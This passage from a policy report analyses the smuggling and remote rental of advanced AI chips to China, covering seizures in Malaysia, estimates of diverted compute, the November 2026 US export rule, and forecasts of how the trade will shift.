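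The second seizure, on October 15, consisted of 30 servers worth $12.2 million. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that officials linked it to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including the one in June. The October servers were worth about $407,000 each, compared with about $180,000 in June, so they probably contained more or newer chips. Officials did not name the final destination in either case.

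These seizures do not fit well with a simple version of the route-switching model, which predicts that smugglers would avoid Malaysia after the permit rule. Nearly a year later, they were bringing servers into the country from elsewhere in Asia. Customs officials said listing Malaysia as a transit destination helped the syndicate avoid restrictions on the way to the next country. Malaysia may have remained useful because its large data-centre industry makes it a believable destination for servers.

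But the permit rule also made smuggling through Malaysia more visible. Before July 2025, the same shipments would not have needed a Malaysian permit, so customs officers had less reason to stop them. Two seizures in 2026 therefore do not show that traffic was higher than in 2024. The June cargo was also small compared with the suspected trade. The gap in the trade records averages $133 million a month over 24 months, and the cargo was worth about three days of that average.

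The Straits Times reports that Malaysia had earlier investigated claims in 2025 that a Chinese company was using Nvidia servers there to develop AI, and had found no evidence of illegal trade in advanced chips. An investigation of servers in use might not uncover servers passing through an airport.

### Whether the trade moved to another country

A forecaster in July 2025 might have expected diversion to move from Malaysia to Thailand, Indonesia, India or Vietnam. To confirm such a move, an analyst would need Taiwan's monthly exports to each country under the same customs code, before and after the permit rule, and the number of servers ordered by each country's own data centres and factories. So far, no one has convincingly matched a fall in exports to Malaysia with a rise in exports to one of these countries.

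Epoch AI launched a database of chip imports in October 2026 that could eventually help show how trade changes after countries tighten their rules. It combines customs records with data on domestic production to estimate where AI chips end up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the US share of computing capacity since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including Chinese-made chips, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. A large percentage change in Thailand's imports could therefore be too small to notice in the world total. Estimates based on customs records may also count smuggled chips in the wrong country, because the last declared destination may be false.

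Even a clear rise in a neighbouring country's chip imports would have an obvious lawful explanation. Lee (2026), in *AI server supply chain expansion accelerates across Southeast Asia*, reports that Thailand, Malaysia and Vietnam have become the region's main centres for making AI servers. Manufacturers there need to import chips whether or not smugglers have changed routes.

Trade in chipmaking equipment shows that a change in the country of shipment does not necessarily indicate diversion. A Nikkei Asia analysis presented in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* found that in 2025 China imported more of this equipment from Malaysia and Singapore than from the United States, though American companies remained a vital source of advanced tools. An American company can lawfully cause such a shift by supplying Chinese customers from its factories in South-East Asia.

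The figures for 2026 will be even harder to interpret because of the licensed H200s waiting in Hong Kong. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent months. Some servers with powerful Nvidia chips are entering China legally again, so a rise in recorded imports is weaker evidence of diversion than it was.

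*Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Taiwan was investigating with the United States how AI servers reached China through third countries, and was considering wider export controls. Because Taiwan is nearer the source of the trade, its controls would affect many routes at once, so an analyst could not attribute every later change in Malaysia's imports to Malaysia's own rules.

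### Small shipments through Vietnam and India

Records of individual shipments avoid some of the problems with national totals because they can show the product and the companies involved. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 exports of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is less than the price of one eight-H100 server in the order cited by CNAS.

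The total is only 0.4% of the gap between the Malaysian and Chinese records. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that documents mentioned by name. This method is likely to miss careful smugglers, who have good reason to omit the names. For example, it would not have found the servers in the Malaysian seizures, which were shipped as "components".

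An earlier investigation by All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a group that works from public records, describes two of these routes in more detail. It found six shipments of A100 and H100 chips, worth $642,060, bound for two Chinese companies. One route ran from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan to Vietnam. Etron Vietnam Technologies then exported the chips to Suzhou Etron Technologies in China in July and October 2024. The names suggest that the two companies are related, in which case the chips may have moved within one business group without a broker. The other route ran from India through Malaysia to China. C4ADS may have included some of the same shipments, so adding the two totals could count them twice.

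In separate work with *The New York Times*, C4ADS reviewed trade records and more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents. It found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan that were marked as containing restricted chips, and then send on similar hardware.

Diversion through Vietnam was therefore under way a year before Malaysia introduced its permit, so if more cases from Vietnam appear after July 2025, they may involve an old route that investigators have only just noticed. The combined total for three countries over three years suggests that smugglers used several countries at the same time, as Iran did to supply Yemen, but it cannot show whether they shifted from one to another.

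C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, about $30,000 each. The chips were part of larger contracts with companies that lacked official credentials. The purchases came after Malaysia's permit rule, but some of the chips could have been in China for years.

### Two ways to estimate the total

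Neither trade records nor seizures give a total, so Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents starts from reported cases and the market inside China. It covers chips that physically entered China, but not chips that Chinese customers use abroad.

The first method estimates total diversion from alleged cases. Epoch AI lists cases involving about 282,000 H100-equivalents, excluding attempts known to have failed. It reduces this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then divides by the share of diversion it thinks has become known. A rough calculation using the middle of Epoch AI's range for each case, and its assumption that reports are about 80% accurate, gives about 150,000 H100-equivalents before the division. The total is then 600,000 if a quarter of diversion becomes known, 1.5 million if only 10% does, and about 190,000 if 80%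 does.

The detection rate therefore matters more than almost anything in the case files. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 25%. Its main text gives a 90% range of 10–80%, but one of its notes gives 10–60%. It based the rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, where estimated detection rates are 25% and 33%. Epoch AI argues that detection should be more common for chips than for many illegal goods, because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier deals. But no data on chip smuggling confirm the rate.

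The second method estimates smuggling from resale in China. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells, then adds chips that bypass the open market. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025. A typical seller might handle 204 to 12,000 chips a year. If 75 sellers each sold 1,600 chips a year and together handled 82% of all smuggled chips, the annual total would be about 146,000 chips.

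| Method | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The two medians are fairly close, but they are not fully independent because some cases appear in both estimates. Both ranges are also so wide that they would probably overlap even if one method were badly wrong. Agreement with earlier estimates is less reassuring because Epoch AI based much of its resale method on work by the think tank CNAS, which estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk also started from the CNAS figure to produce its cumulative estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

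Advertisements are a doubtful guide to volume. CNAS found that listings for servers gave an average stock of about 1,200 chips, while listings for separate cards gave about 400. Together, the listings implied that around 100,000 H100s were for sale at once in December 2024, about 70% of CNAS's estimate for a full year of smuggling. Several sellers may have been advertising the same chips, or chips they did not yet have. CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

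Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing power tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of smuggled chips rose by only about two-thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000, because smugglers increasingly handled the more powerful B200 and B300. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates cannot be used to test the effect of a closure because a change around the H20 ban is partly built into the model. Epoch AI spread the 2024 total across quarters according to H100 production and split 2025 into periods before, during and after the ban.

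### Super Micro's buyer and Megaspeed

Two cases account for 89% of the total in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. Epoch AI attributes about 141,000 H100-equivalents to Super Micro's unnamed buyer in South-East Asia and up to about 111,000 to Megaspeed. It treats the buyer and Megaspeed as separate companies, partly because reports suggested that Megaspeed bought its hardware from Nvidia directly and from another server maker, Aivres. If the two cases involve the same servers, Epoch AI has counted them twice.

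The December 2026 indictment weakens that reasoning about suppliers. Prosecutors allege that a Super Micro co-founder helped arrange orders for Megaspeed through other companies, so Megaspeed's supply was more closely tied to Super Micro than Epoch AI could have known in April. But Super Micro stopped selling to Megaspeed in late February 2025, and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers allegedly moved from the unnamed buyer to China that April and May. So the buyer was probably a different company, as Epoch AI assumed.

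Separate companies could still have handled some of the same servers. Those servers would be double counted only if the unnamed buyer passed them to Megaspeed, they appear in Megaspeed's import records, and their chips are among the roughly 50,000 missing from its sites. Nothing in the allegations establishes this. The orders that prosecutors describe could instead involve additional chips, since other companies placed them and they may not appear in Megaspeed's import records.

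Even complete overlap would change the estimate less than the uncertainty about detection does. If each case is set to the middle of Epoch AI's range, removing Megaspeed would cut the diversion estimate by about 29%, from 530,000 to roughly 380,000 H100-equivalents. The combined estimate would fall by a smaller percentage because the resale method does not depend on the Megaspeed case. The indictment makes it less likely that Megaspeed's network diverted nothing, which Epoch AI's model still allows.

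## Renting chips abroad instead of moving them

Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which probably provide more computing capacity than the smuggled ones. A developer in Shanghai can send data to a chip in Malaysia and download the finished model. Arms smuggling has no equivalent, because a rocket has to be delivered.

Some uses require possessing the chip itself. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Tan (2026) gives autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions as examples. Tan considers rented computing power more than sufficient for training advanced models, analysing intelligence and most commercial work.

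### What a Chinese developer gains and loses

Before November 2026, the main advantage of renting was that it was generally legal. It also let Chinese companies use chips that they had little hope of importing with a licence. Tan cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, through an Indonesian data centre. A chip that stays in Indonesia also needs no import licence from Beijing, and its owner can get it repaired, whereas Nvidia refuses to service diverted hardware.

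Renting may cost no more than smuggling. In December 2025 the Chinese technology company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or $80,000 a chip. The H100 servers in the order that CNAS cites cost $50,000 a chip, but a B200 is more than twice as powerful, and a rental price normally also covers the building, electricity and maintenance.

Customers who rent chips lose some control over them. Tan writes that Chinese companies have reserved much of South-East Asia's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years, long enough for several newer generations of chips to appear. A provider can also cut off a customer remotely, while a smuggled server keeps running after the police arrest the broker who sold it. Tan describes this dependence as leverage Washington can use only once, because Chinese companies would then look for alternatives.

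ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that network delays probably prevent Chinese companies from using chips abroad for large-scale training. A reader commented that distance should not be a barrier, and that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad probably matter more. The reader's point about distance is more convincing, because the fastest connections in training have to be between the chips, and the data can already be on site. Tan also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, trained their latest models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.

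### The hard drives flown to Malaysia

But getting the data to the site can be slow. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*, which draws on *The Wall Street Journal*, describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur in 2025. Each carried 15 hard drives holding 80 terabytes apiece, or 4.8 petabytes between them. Sending that much over a 10-gigabit-per-second line would take about 44 days at full speed, and the *Journal*'s sources said that transferring it online without attracting attention would have taken too long. The engineers took the drives to a data centre where their company had rented 300 Nvidia servers. The trip had taken several months to prepare.

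The company had previously trained a model at the same data centre under a rental agreement signed by its Singapore subsidiary. After Singapore tightened its controls on AI exports, the company registered an entity in Malaysia at the Malaysian provider's request and signed through it instead, while the chips stayed where they were.

Customs records would not show this change, because only some hard drives crossed a border. It probably also took much less time than the two to four months exporters needed to find new routes to Russia, since registering a company is easier than moving servers. The provider, not the Chinese company, proposed the change. A forecast that considers only what buyers will do would overlook providers, which lose revenue if a customer can't sign.

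### How much capacity Chinese companies rent

Nobody has published a count of the chips that Chinese companies rent. In August 2026, BIS was still mapping how these companies rented chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their capacity served companies headquartered in China, and none would say.

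| Estimate | Rented capacity, in H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | 1.03 million (range 600,000 to 1.8 million) | Simulation of known projects, with an allowance for undiscovered ones |
| King | 670,000 to about 9 million, probably near the low end | Reported rentals; all capacity available to rent |
| Institute for Progress | 1 million in 2026, 2.8 million by the end of 2027 | Forecast from October 2026 |

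The top of the range in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) assumes that Chinese companies rent every chip that could be available to them, so it is a ceiling rather than a serious estimate of what they use. King starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the main chip designers sold from 2022 to 2025. He then removes sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services, which leaves about 16 million. Subtracting the capacity reserved for leading American AI developers leaves 11 million, and a closer look at Nvidia's smaller customers reduces that to the ceiling of about 9 million.

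King's low end comes from rentals that journalists and companies have reported. It is fairly close to ChinaTalk's figure, but the two aren't independent because both rely on public reports of many of the same projects. King's low end would exclude a large unreported rental, and ChinaTalk's figure would include it only through a rough allowance for undiscovered projects.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made its forecast before the November rule, so it is a useful baseline for judging the rule. According to ServerNews, a Russian trade publication, the institute expected the total computing power available to China to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million in 2027. Renting would supply 1.8 million of the additional 4.2 million, and its share of the total would rise from about 22% to 32%.

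Malaysia seems to be the most important location. The biggest variable in ChinaTalk's simulation is a cluster in Johor associated with ByteDance and Oracle, an American cloud company. The simulation also includes projects by Tencent and Alibaba across South-East Asia, and smaller amounts of capacity in the United States, Europe and elsewhere in Asia. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably rent chips in the United States too, though there is little information about this. They may prefer other countries because American intelligence agencies can collect information more easily inside the United States.

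The providers range from large American companies such as Oracle to "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. ChinaTalk considers neoclouds the least understood part of the market. Its author had heard many stories of Chinese customers persistently asking them for capacity, but did not know how many neoclouds had agreed.

### Why most of it was not smuggling

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules, and repeated this in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that a data centre could therefore give remote access to customers in countries where it would have needed a licence to send the chips.

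Adding ChinaTalk's million rented H100-equivalents to Epoch AI's 660,000 smuggled ones is therefore reasonable only as an estimate of the computing power available to China. It would be misleading to use the sum as a measure of diversion.

Some of the rental arrangements may still have broken the rules. ChinaTalk's simulation includes dedicated clusters that Chinese companies built abroad. If a Chinese company or its subsidiary owned the chips, the headquarters control had required a licence since November 2023, wherever the cluster was. In its new rule, BIS also makes claims about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese customers, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims "significant but contestable". Megaspeed's chips would count as rented if Chinese customers used them in Malaysia, and as smuggled if the company sent them to China.

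### The new control on data centres

The end-use control in the November 2026 rule covers foreign data centres in every country, unlike the same rule's licence requirement for five named countries. A company needs a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a country, if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS will review applications case by case. The requirement also covers indirect access, such as when a Chinese user goes through another cloud company.

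"Significant" means a combined total processing performance above 12 million. *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, equates 790 million on the same measure to roughly 50,000 H100s. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or 333 B200s (42 eight-chip servers). All three rentals described above exceed the threshold if INF Tech's chips were B200s and the servers in the hard-drive case each had eight H100s.

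| Customer | Rented hardware | Total processing performance | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company in the hard-drive case | 300 servers | 38 million | 3 |
| INF Tech | 2,300 Blackwell chips | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent | 15,000 B200 chips | 540 million | 45 |

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share work and data like one facility. The rule also covers changes of use. A data centre that opens with only Japanese customers and later takes on large Chinese customers needs a licence at that point, even if its operator was not involved in the original export.

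The rule is based on a company's ultimate parent, so registering a Malaysian subsidiary, as the company in the hard-drive case did, would now help only if the provider failed to discover who the parent was.

BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees. It considers them less of a threat to national security. But the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, so a provider relying on the exception needs a way to tell what its customer is using them for.

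Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to such companies have 90 days from November 19, until about February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The public can comment on the rule until January 19, which leaves BIS about four weeks to change the threshold or the exception before the deadline.

The penalty affects a provider's future chip purchases more than the chips it already has. A cloud company that plans to keep expanding with Nvidia hardware has much to lose, like the smuggler in the earlier example who stops because he would lose a valuable supplier if a shipment were seized. A company that built one data centre for one Chinese customer has less reason to comply, especially if the contract has several years left.

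### Where the demand could go

Chinese companies began looking for overseas capacity before the rule appeared. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report from November 12, cites three unnamed people who said companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad because they feared tighter US restrictions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026), one major Chinese cloud provider had discussed locking in overseas capacity, and smaller AI developers were considering South-East Asia. The rule took effect a week later and singled out four countries in that region, so if the report is right, some customers were turning to a region where a closure was about to take effect.

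Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, looked to Europe mainly for capacity to run models but also asked about clusters for training them. These enquiries are a sign of demand moving between regions, though they may not lead to contracts. The end-use control also applies in Europe, so Moonshot would benefit only if Europe had more free capacity or European providers checked their customers less carefully. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls, among other measures, which should discourage governments from competing for this business.

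The most obvious exception is the United States itself, because BIS wrote the control for data centres abroad. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Before the rule, Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in America instead. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House of Representatives has passed, would close this gap by treating remote access as an export.

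Washington might even prefer Chinese companies to rent from American firms. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) examines a scenario in which the Trump administration channels the rentals through large US cloud companies. The American lead would then peak in 2027, at seven times the computing power available to Chinese companies, and shrink to between three and five times in 2030. In another scenario, strict enforcement would raise the lead in 2027 from six times to twelve. That scenario also assumes a crackdown on smuggling and an end to H200 licences, so the difference cannot be attributed to the rental rule alone.

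Demand could also spread over many small sites. If the threshold applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, replacing ChinaTalk's million H100-equivalents would take about 1,350 unlinked data centres, each just under the limit, which is hardly practical for the whole market. A company that only answers users' questions could use a few such sites, but one that trains large models needs thousands of closely connected chips in one place. Training should therefore be harder to move to small sites than everyday use.

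When rentals are scarce, some customers may turn back to smuggled hardware. In the models of route choice, the rental price limits what buyers will pay for a smuggled chip, so they will pay more as rentals become scarcer. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported on November 9 that Nvidia was requiring its cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese, and that the black-market price of a B300 rack had surged to $2.8 million. The timing fits this explanation, but tighter enforcement against smugglers could also have raised the price.

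The supply of second-hand chips may grow at the same time. According to Nanos and colleagues, by early December operators that had signed Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had suspended loans for related projects. Most of those chips may go to lawful buyers, but a forced sale also gives brokers a chance to buy used servers for diversion. A measure against renting could therefore make physical diversion easier and more profitable.

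### What a provider can learn about its customers

A cloud provider can notice a problem after the sale more easily than a server maker can. Super Micro's auditors had to visit a warehouse, where staff allegedly showed them replicas. A cloud provider houses the chips itself and knows how many each customer has reserved, for how long, and who pays.

A provider may not know who is behind a customer. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, but shell companies can hide it. A customer can also conceal its location or divide its work among several providers. Each provider may then see a modest order, and only a regulator with records from all of them could add up the total. King is not aware of any provider that gives the US government figures on its Chinese customers.

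Knowing what the customer is computing is even harder. Tan reports that cloud providers have the technical ability to monitor their users' work but generally say they do not, partly to protect privacy. The amount of computing power and the pattern of use might distinguish a long training run from a video recommender, but to be certain, a provider would have to look more closely than many customers would accept. Tan suggests starting with audits of customers that exceed a set amount of computing power, which would spare most ordinary users.

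### Objections from the industry and host countries

Cloud companies object mainly to the cost. Tan expects them to do most of the checking because BIS already struggles to enforce its hardware rules, and the work would raise their expenses and drive away some customers. Nvidia also argues that wide access to American computing power keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Supporters of controls reply that the same access helps Chinese developers catch up with American ones.

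Tan adds that host countries would lose revenue and business relationships, and that foreign governments are wary of American authority over data centres on their soil. South-East Asian governments have a particular interest because large American cloud companies alone are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Some operators might respond by buying Chinese chips, which come without American conditions.

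That threat is weaker in the short term than it sounds, because Chinese chip makers have very few AI chips to export. A provider that gave up Nvidia's products to keep its Chinese tenants would have trouble filling its data centre with replacement chips. The threat will become more serious if Chinese production grows, but Beijing can already retaliate in other ways. After the United States extended its export controls to Chinese-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets, until the two governments agreed a one-year truce.

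## The November 2026 rule as a test of rival forecasts

Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand all appear in the court cases on diverted servers. The rule tests the route-switching model better than Malaysia's 2025 permit requirement does, because smugglers who leave one of these countries can't simply switch to a neighbouring one on the list. At least three forecasts of what they will do are plausible, and public figures from 2027 should help to choose between them.

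### The licence requirement for five countries

BIS says the five countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The licence requirement covers transfers within each country as well as exports and re-exports to it, so a Malaysian company may now need a licence to sell its used servers to another Malaysian company. The rule's control on data centres with large Chinese customers is separate and applies worldwide.

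Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need a licence, provided the seller reports the transaction. Microsoft can therefore keep equipping its Malaysian data centres without one, while a Malaysian or Japanese competitor has to apply.

Many countries outside the five are also restricted. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule restores the licence requirements for Country Groups D:1 and D:4, the BIS groups for countries that raise national security and missile technology concerns. When BIS extended its chip controls to these groups in October 2023, they included Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. India and Japan were in neither group. In a forecast, an "unlisted" country means one like India or Japan, where an ordinary buyer still needs no licence.

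BIS announced the rule on November 15, and it took effect four days later, with a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already in transit. This left much less time for stockpiling than the AI Diffusion Rule had, although some Chinese companies were already rushing to secure capacity because they feared new restrictions. January 2027 will be the first full month after the grace period, so it is a sensible starting point for comparisons.

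### What BIS seems to expect

BIS controlled five countries together, which suggests it expected that controlling Malaysia alone would not be enough because diversion would move elsewhere. BIS has not published a forecast of this displacement, but models of route choice would also predict it.

Brazil is harder to explain, because it is on another continent and none of the seven known prosecutions involves it. BIS may have evidence that it has not released, or it may have listed Brazil as a place where the trade could go next. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for the choice. If BIS listed Brazil in advance, it was in effect using the route-switching model. In that case, if no smuggling through Brazil occurred in 2027, it would be impossible to tell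 whether the listing had worked or nobody had planned to go there.

The Secretary of Commerce can add any other country to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS probably expects the trade to move, since it would otherwise have little use for this power. The power may also discourage smugglers from moving, because a broker who spends months setting up a believable company in a new country could lose that work as soon as the country is listed. But BIS will usually want evidence before it adds a country, and that evidence may come slowly. In three of the American cases, the alleged scheme began 26 to 34 months before the charges.

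BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export-control system as possible consequences. Foreign companies and individuals involved could face temporary export bans or being added to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. These threats apply even to countries that have never been smuggling hubs, and they shift some enforcement to governments that can search warehouses and question company directors themselves.

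The threats may be less credible against important partners. Western diplomats have hesitated to press Oman about arms smuggling because they need its mediators, and Washington could find similar reasons not to punish India or Japan.

### Weapons and AI servers compared

Iran's experience is useful for a forecast only where the two trades work in similar ways.

| Feature | Iranian arms for Hezbollah and the Houthis | AI servers for China | Consequence for a forecast |
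|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and motive | A state seeking military influence | Brokers seeking profit, paid by Chinese customers | Chip smugglers should give up sooner as losses rise |
| Number of suppliers | Iran for advanced missiles, many factories for drone parts | One main chip designer and a small group of server makers | Pressure on sellers can affect many chip routes at once |
| Legal trade to hide in | Fuel trucks, fishing boats, containers of electronics | Lawful trade in identical servers | Smugglers benefit from places where lawful traffic is growing |
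| Value per kilogram | Roughly $100 to $250 for an attack drone | Roughly $3,000 for an H100 server | Freight costs hardly limit the choice of country for chips |
| Transport | Trucks, dhows, cargo ships, even a donkey | Ordinary commercial freight | A change of vehicle matters much less for chips |
| Need for servicing | Training and spare parts, which Iran can provide | Power, cooling and repairs, without Nvidia's support | Diverted servers are worth less to large users |
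| Substitutes | Other weapons, local assembly | Renting, licensed chips, Chinese chips | Chip smuggling can shrink without buyers losing all their computing power |

The values per kilogram are rough. Common estimates for Iran's Shahed attack drone are about 200 kg and $20,000 to $50,000. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kg, and CNAS cites an order in which each one cost $400,000.

The difference in suppliers matters most. Iran both makes the missiles and organises the smuggling, so nobody can ask the manufacturer to check its customers. Nvidia has to obey the law of the country trying to stop chip diversion, and it can turn away a suspicious buyer anywhere in the world.

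Two patterns in Iranian arms smuggling may still apply to chip diversion. Iran used several routes at once, and the al-Tanf shipment followed a surge in lawful traffic.

### Shipments move to unlisted countries

On this forecast, most of the trade survives by moving to countries where buyers need no licence. Smugglers can afford the move, since the alleged profit of about $286,000 a server in the Keelung case would pay for several more middlemen. They could also replace a buyer in Malaysia with one in India and keep the same financier and Chinese customers, much as Russia's buyers of Western processors turned to Hong Kong.

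No analyst seems to have published this forecast for the November rule. BIS comes closest, by giving itself the power to add countries. The timing is inferred from the sanctions on Russia, after which new routes appeared within two to four months. The same delay would put the first signs of a move between mid-January and mid-March 2027.

India and Japan are reasonable candidates because each has already come up in an investigation. C4ADS found restricted chips moving through India, and US prosecutors say a Super Micro co-founder asked a broker to have a Japanese company place an order. A forecaster should commit to a short list before Taiwan publishes its January export figures. The list should also be more accurate than a simple guess that the trade will go to whichever unlisted country imported the most AI servers in 2026.

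Even a correct forecast could be hard to confirm. The unexplained gap between Malaysian and Chinese records averages $133 million a month. If trade of that value moved to a country that imports $200 million of servers a month, its imports would rise by 67%. In a country that imports $2 billion a month, they would rise by less than 7%, which could easily be ordinary growth. Smugglers need buyers whose orders look believable, so they are more likely to choose the larger importer, where analysts would have more trouble detecting the added trade.

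Some evidence also counts against the forecast. After Super Micro stopped selling to Megaspeed, the network allegedly looked for another company rather than a safer country, and Malaysia's permit rule did not keep smugglers away from its main airport. Smugglers may also have less need to move at first, because many servers are already inside the five countries. Diverting one of those servers in 2027 will break the new rule without adding to the country's imports.

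### The flow shrinks because few companies supply the goods

A smuggler can register a new company in a day or two but cannot replace Nvidia. On this forecast, the licence requirement makes sellers check their customers so much more carefully that smugglers run out of suppliers while they still have countries to route through. Both attempts to order servers through Thailand failed, although Thailand was open at the time. In the worked example of a smuggler with two routes, losing a valuable supplier also left very little room for displacement.

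Nvidia has tightened its own checks since the rule appeared. On November 30 it said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It also announced a new national security team. It will send inspectors to data centres, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026).

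Nvidia now also demands that neoclouds list their customers, and how much capacity each customer needs, before it allocates any chips. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, attributes this to a report in The Information. Nvidia can reportedly take chips back if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule. Demand still exceeds supply, so a neocloud that loses its allocation would struggle to replace it.

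Nvidia supports part of this forecast when it calls diversion "a recipe for failure", though it has an interest in showing that it can police its own sales. Rhodium Group has modelled a successful crackdown on smuggling, but it assumes that success rather than arguing for it. Otherwise, the claim that a short list of suppliers will shrink the whole flow is an inference from the court cases and the models.

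The main objection also comes from those cases, because several defendants worked for the companies whose checks are supposed to stop smuggling. Data centres' sales of second-hand chips would also escape much of this pressure.

### Buyers turn to renting, legal purchases or Chinese chips

If Chinese companies can get computing power in other ways, they have less reason to pay smugglers. Renting probably already provides more capacity than smuggling, and the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong could add much more. Beijing is also encouraging its companies to use Chinese processors. Smugglers might then have trouble selling servers even if they could still deliver them through many countries.

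Tan expected part of this, a shift to renting in the United States, and Rhodium Group has modelled rentals through large American cloud companies. The claim that licensed purchases and Chinese chips would replace smuggled ones is an inference with weaker support.

All these alternatives depend on governments. The November rule already limits large rentals abroad, and imports of H200s need approval from both BIS and Beijing. The US Congress may restrict them further through three bills that lawmakers want to attach to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the main one, the AI Overwatch Act. The act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and target remote access.

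The MATCH Act, another of the three, would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. Its targets include equipment from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and the Dutch and Japanese governments would have 150 days to align their controls. The act would make it harder for Chinese manufacturers to produce substitutes for smuggled chips, though probably not in 2027, since they can keep using the machines they have.

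### Signs to watch in 2027

The forecasts can all be partly right. If the five countries passed on 100 servers a month before the rule, 40 might later go through India, 30 might disappear for lack of a supplier, and the buyers of the remaining 30 might rent instead. Supporters of every forecast could then claim success, so each forecast needs a numerical threshold set in advance. For the forecast that the trade will move, a reasonable minimum is that more than half of the lost flow reappears in unlisted countries.

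| Forecast | Signs in its favour | Signs against it | Main confounders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments move | Taiwan's server exports to an unlisted country surge, and a gap opens between that country's records and China's | Servers found in China trace back to sales made in the five countries after November 2026 | New data centres and server factories; closer inspections |
| The flow shrinks | Black-market prices rise while fewer restricted chips appear in Chinese procurement records | Prices and quantities stay about the same | Better concealment; a new generation of chips |
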